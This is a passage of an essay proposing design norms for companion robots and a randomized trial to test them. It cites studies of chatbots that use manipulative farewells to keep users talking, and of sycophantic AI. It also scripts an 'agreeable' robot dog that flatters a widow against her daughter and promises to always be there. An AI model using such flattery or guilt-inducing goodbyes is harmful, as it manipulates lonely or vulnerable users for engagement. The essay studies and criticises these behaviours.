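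Some owners want a robot that needs them, and this norm has a real drawback for them. But it still allows some simulated needs, as long as the robot drops a request when its owner is busy and doesn't act increasingly hungry, lonely or frightened until somebody gives in.

### Letting people leave

When a user wants to go, the robot should say goodbye and stop talking. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people chatting longer, but not because people were enjoying themselves. Users therefore lose very little if a robot never uses such farewells.

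A robot can't rely on hearing "goodbye" to detect that its owner is leaving. In three chatbot datasets, De Freitas and colleagues found an explicit farewell in only 12% to 23% of conversations, although the share passed half in the longest ones. At home, people often just put on a coat without saying goodbye. A robot that can recognize this should treat it as a goodbye, and it shouldn't whimper, follow its owner to the door or stand in the way.

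Real dogs do all of these things, and many owners find it touching. But a real dog is unhappy when left, which gives its owner a reason to come home sooner. The robot's whimper gives no such reason, and it comes from a company that may profit from the extra attention. A maker could still reasonably say that a robot dog that never minds being left is a poor imitation.

There are exceptions. A robot may mention a stove that has been left on. And if someone who has talked about suicide says goodbye, the robot should offer the crisis referral that several laws already require.

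### The other people in a user's life

A robot should never claim to be better company than people, even when its owner says it is. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that chatbots may add to a person's existing social network but don't effectively substitute for it. The finding is only a correlation, but a company with no evidence that its robot can replace a friend shouldn't have the robot say it can.

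The claim might be true for some owners. A robot is probably better company than a son who shouts, and someone with such a son might find a robot evasive if it won't say so. The robot can agree that shouting is wrong without offering to replace the son. It can also say that it is easier to be with than a person, which is accurate and leaves open whether easier is better.

A companion robot needs more tact to support people's relationships. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, asked 23 people connected with a Swiss nursing home what they would want from a robot that reminds residents about therapy and walks them there. Five were residents, three were relatives, and most of the others were caregivers or therapists. The researchers asked open questions and also had participants choose the most important values for each of the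 robot's tasks from cards naming 14 values, such as privacy and respect.

Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They also cared about calmness, which the researchers had not expected to matter so much. Residents wanted the robot to notice whether they were in the mood to talk, and one didn't want to deal with it every day. Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse therapy. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide", and a therapist said staff normally try at least twice before giving up.

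A companion robot could follow a gentler version of that rule for social contact, which is less urgent than therapy. It might offer to call a friend its owner has mentioned fondly, accept a refusal, and wait several days before offering again. The offer may still be painful for someone who has outlived her friends, and the robot should stop making it if she says there is nobody to call. The Swiss study can't show whether such offers lead to more calls, because it covered one home and a robot with a different job, and it recorded people's preferences without measuring the results of following them.

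### Users with dementia and children

A robot should disagree much less with someone who has dementia. If a woman says her late husband will be home for dinner, correcting her may only cause fresh grief. The robot should contradict her only to prevent harm, and its maker should let carers switch off cries or meows that she might take as signs of hunger. These rules are based on the small studies in which robotic pets distressed some people with dementia, but no trial has tested them.

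Safety may also justify more interference. Some caregivers in the Swiss home thought that residents who can't judge danger should not walk back from therapy alone, even if they want to. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff, who can step in if necessary. They also want it to ask permission before telling staff that a resident feels unwell. This is a sensible compromise for someone who understands the question. For someone who doesn't, the resident and family should settle the matter in advance, while the resident can still take part.

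Having two sets of rules means someone must decide which set applies. A robot that guessed from conversation might begin humoring a healthy woman who had only forgotten a name. The user and the people who care for her should make that choice and review it as her condition changes.

Children need protection from feeling responsible for a robot. Namvarpour and colleagues found in the posts they analyzed that a chatbot's apparent emotions could make an offline relationship feel like a betrayal. They also suggest that teenagers could come to judge slower and less predictable people by the chatbot's constant responsiveness. A child's robot should therefore never act jealous or hurt. It should welcome other children into a game and end a session after a reasonable time. Where the law allows such toys, parents should learn before buying one that their child may become deeply attached to it.

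It is harder to say how much parents should see. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, propose a dashboard that shows how often a child uses the robot and analyzes the child's language for signs of attachment. That might reassure the parents of a six-year-old, but a 14-year-old who confides in a robot about her parents could reasonably object to software that reports her feelings to them. A better dashboard for teenagers would report hours of use and keep conversations private, except in an emergency.

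### When the service ends

A companion robot should keep some of its abilities when its maker stops supporting it, and owners should get several months' notice. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown of the robot Moxie. Opinions were almost evenly split on whether such a service should have to continue. Supporters suggested building in offline functions, releasing a final software update or letting families run their own servers. The software that Moxie's maker eventually released was too technical for most families to use.

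Opponents asked who would pay once the company was bankrupt. This objection is convincing only against a duty that begins at bankruptcy. Yang and colleagues suggest that companies could arrange insurance, an escrow fund or a written transition plan before selling a robot, though buyers would presumably pay more for the robot. The risk of bankruptcy is real. TechFirst's *Just maybe, the robot you actually want isn't a humanoid* puts the failure rate of consumer companion robots at "roughly 100%", which is an understandable exaggeration.

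Other opponents thought that children would be better off without the robot, or that losing it would teach them about loss. Perhaps so, but a company's bankruptcy is a poor time to begin teaching this. Participants had just watched children cry, which may have increased support for continuing the service. The survey also did not seek out families who had owned a Moxie.

How a service ends may matter as much as whether it ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied Reddit posts about losing AI companions. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure, while those who thought a change might be reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it. This is only a correlation, and people who choose to leave are probably more ready to do so. The finding still suggests that a company shouldn't hint that a robot may return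 if it won't, and that owners should be able to choose a last day within the notice period.

One of the researchers' designs goes further and gives the companion, a small cloud, a limited life from the start. Owners would know to expect its end, but they would also suffer a loss the maker could have avoided.

*Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a computer science student, is asking older people in Canada what should happen to a companion robot and the personal data it holds after its owner dies. Until there is a better answer, the robot could ask its owner to decide this during setup, and its maker could delete the data if the owner never chose.

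### What counts as success

The makers of Familiar, a bear-like robot due in 2027, have proposed the best measure of success so far, which is whether owners end up "more connected" to their lives, "not more attached to the machine", as co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino. Renfrew says the company doesn't profit from the time people spend with the robot. Colin Angle told TechFirst that the robot is meant to get people out into the world to meet others. It might notice someone scrolling on a phone for 45 minutes and suggest a walk.

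This is a much better standard than hours of use, by which a lonely owner's worst week would count as a success. It is also better than early customer ratings. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that designing for those ratings would tend to make a robot friendlier than people want in the long run.

But nobody can yet check whether Familiar meets its makers' standard, and neither interview explains how they would measure it. To find out, the company would have to compare owners with similar people who are still waiting for a robot.

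Even a good measure could be misused, because some people are content with little company and a frail owner may have sound reasons to stay home. Recording every visitor to prove a robot's social benefits would also make the robot unpleasant to live with. Occasional voluntary surveys would be less intrusive, though they would provide less information.

### A complaint about a daughter

Suppose an 80-year-old widow without dementia has a talking robot dog. She tells it, "You're better company than my daughter. She hardly ever calls." The dog's response depends on its design.

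An agreeable dog trots over, rests its chin on her knee and wags its tail. "I'd never leave you waiting like that," it says. "You deserve better, and you'll always have me."

The widow would probably like this reply, but it accepts that her daughter is at fault, offers the dog as a replacement, and makes a promise that only the manufacturer can keep. She may also criticize her daughter more often if the dog comes to her knee every time she does. Chatbot experiments could not have detected that effect, because it depends on the dog's movements.

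A scolding robot dog backs away, flattens its ears and turns its head. It says, "That's unfair. Your daughter has a job and children. You should call her instead of complaining to me."

The scolding dog adds friction, but it has no more information than the agreeable one about why the daughter hasn't called. It also punishes a mild complaint by acting hurt. The widow might phone her daughter, but she might just as easily stop telling the dog anything or put it in a closet.

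A robot dog that follows the norms stays where it is and turns its head toward her. "It sounds as if you miss her," it says. "I'm easy company because I'm a machine and I'm always here. I don't know why she hasn't called. Would you like to ring her, or talk about it first?"

If she wants neither, the dog says "All right", lies down and doesn't raise the subject again that evening. If she talks about it and says that her daughter has never helped her, the dog replies, "You told me she drove you to the hospital in March," and doesn't press the point. When the telephone rings, the dog stops talking and stays on the rug.

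If the widow says instead that her daughter shouts at her and takes her money, the dog shouldn't suggest ringing the daughter. It should take the complaint seriously and offer to contact someone else the widow trusts, or a service that deals with elder abuse.

The daughter might not want the dog to discuss her in any of these cases. All the relatives in the Swiss study disliked the idea of giving a robot information about the family, and one said it was better not to talk about relatives because someone might misinterpret the remarks. Zhong and Schmiedel conclude that a robot should touch on personal topics only if the resident raises them, and should steer the conversation away from sensitive ones such as family.

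That makes sense in a nursing-home corridor, where other people can overhear. In the widow's living room, changing the subject would be unkind and wouldn't change her view of her daughter. A fairer rule would let the dog discuss the daughter when the widow brings her up, using only what the widow has told it, and forbid it to repeat any of this to visitors. The remark about the hospital also depends on a memory from months ago, which New York's October law would let the dog use only after the company had checked the widow's age.

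The third reply is a little stiff, and on a bad evening the widow might prefer simple sympathy. It is also much harder to build, because the dog must distinguish a grumble from a report of abuse. A maker whose dog can't do this reliably should at least prevent the agreeable reply, which only requires stopping the dog from comparing itself with her family or promising to stay forever.

### The case against these norms

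Adults are entitled to choose company that is bad for them, and many enjoy novels and friends that flatter them. If the widow wants a robot dog that takes her side, it seems presumptuous for an engineer to decide that she needs a more balanced view of her daughter.

This objection is stronger against some norms than others. A ban on obstructing goodbyes, inventing suffering or closing a service without notice restricts the maker and takes almost nothing from the user. Requiring the robot to disagree with the user and encourage her to see people restricts what she can get from it. An adult without dementia should therefore be able to turn those two behaviors down, as long as the robot starts with them on and explains the setting once. Many people would do so, and the norms would then protect those people less.

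People with no realistic alternative to a companion robot have the most to lose if it keeps urging them to seek human company. Even Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the case for friction with Zohar and colleagues, told Nautilus, "There are a lot of lonely people in the world, really lonely." A man who has outlived everyone he knew needs an honest, reliable robot, and repeated reminders to phone a friend are of little use to him.

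The most serious objection may be commercial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a majority of people who had tried three chatbots wanted to keep talking to the most flattering one. If a careful company's robot argues with its customers, they may switch to a careless company's robot that doesn't argue and may also whimper when they leave. In that case, the added friction would have made them worse off.

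That study argues that offering users a choice of styles probably won't be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on how companies build the models. A single company can't do much about its competitors, but it can avoid friction that achieves nothing, such as repeated notices and nagging, and save disagreement for the few occasions when it matters. Rules that apply to every maker would remove the competitive disadvantage, but rules about disagreement are justified only if disagreement works in robots, which nobody has tested.

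### A trial of the main question

A randomized trial could test whether an easy robot makes people seem harder work, and whether warranted disagreement prevents it. It would need four groups:

- an agreeable robot that talks
- the same robot, programmed to disagree when it has good reason
- an inert look-alike with the same body, which neither moves nor talks
- a waiting list, whose members receive a robot when the trial ends

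| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Agreeable robot and waiting list | Having the robot changes how people see each other |
| Agreeable and disagreeing robots | Agreement is at least part of the cause |
| Agreeable robot and inert look-alike | Talk and movement matter, beyond having a new object in the house |

Every participant in the trial would need a friend or relative to turn to, but there is no reason to enroll only isolated people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. The effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than across all confidants, including romantic partners, so the trial should record which confidant each participant chose.

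Six months would be long enough for the novelty to wear off. The researchers would measure three outcomes, at the start and then every month:

- **Expected effort.** Participants describe a current problem and rate how hard it would be to make their confidant understand it.
- **Satisfaction.** They rate how satisfying their recent contact with people has been.
- **Time together.** They keep a diary on a few randomly chosen days and, if they agree, share the length of their phone calls but not the content.

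The confidants should answer questions too. A daughter who lives far away can report whether her mother has become less patient on the phone, and she might not know which robot her mother has. Her answers would help distinguish a change in her mother's standards from a change in her mother's behavior.

The two talking robots must differ only in how they handle disagreement. They should talk equally often and be equally warm. Warmth matters here because the friendlier settings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also made the chatbot more sycophantic. Independent raters could read a sample of conversations to check that disagreement is the only difference. If the disagreeing robot objected only twice a month, the trial would barely test the effects of disagreement.

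The likely effect is small. In the three-week chatbot experiment, the difference in satisfaction was d = 0.20 when divided by the spread in participants' average scores. The same difference of 0.19 points can come out as 0.26 with a narrower measure of spread, but it is safer to plan for the smaller figure. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

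The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For d = 0.20, each group needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people, or 1,568 in all.

The same formula gives the effect that a smaller trial can detect. With 36 people per group, about the size of the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, d is the square root of 2 × 7.84 ÷ 36, or about 0.66. A trial that small would probably miss an effect of 0.20. Finding no effect would also be weak evidence that none exists, since the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.46 on either side of the estimate. With 392 people per group, the interval would extend only 0.14 on either side, so an estimate near zero would be good evidence that any effect is very small.

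The chatbot experiment lost 15.7% of its AI users in three weeks. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit 465 people per group for 392 to finish, and more would probably drop out over six months. Testing all three comparisons in the table also raises the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this increases the number who must finish from 392 to about 523 per group.

Adjusting for starting scores, as in the proposed study of doll buyers, would roughly halve the number of people needed if scores at the beginning and end correlate at 0.7 (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). With both the correction and the adjustment, about 267 people per group would have to finish. At the same dropout rate, the study would need to recruit fewer than 1,300.

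That sample is large for a robotics study but not unrealistic for a state agency that is going to distribute robots anyway. New York's ElliQ program alone would have had enough participants for both talking groups.

The objection to giving lonely people a robot designed to agree with them is weaker if the robot is no more flattering than products already on sale and participants can stop at any time. The researchers should also check on participants regularly and, if one version turns out to be better, offer it to everyone afterward.

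Makers would have a strong reason to adopt the norm on disagreement if people with the agreeable robot came to expect more effort from their confidants than people on the waiting list did, and people with the disagreeing robot didn't. If both robots had the same effect, the cause would more likely be their constant availability or patience, which adding disagreement wouldn't fix. If people spent less time with their confidants but their satisfaction didn't change, that would suggest the robot was displacing time together. If neither robot differed from the waiting list on any outcome, older people would have much less reason to worry about an agreeable robot's effect on their friendships, at least over six months. Teenagers would need a separate study because they are still forming their standards for relationships.
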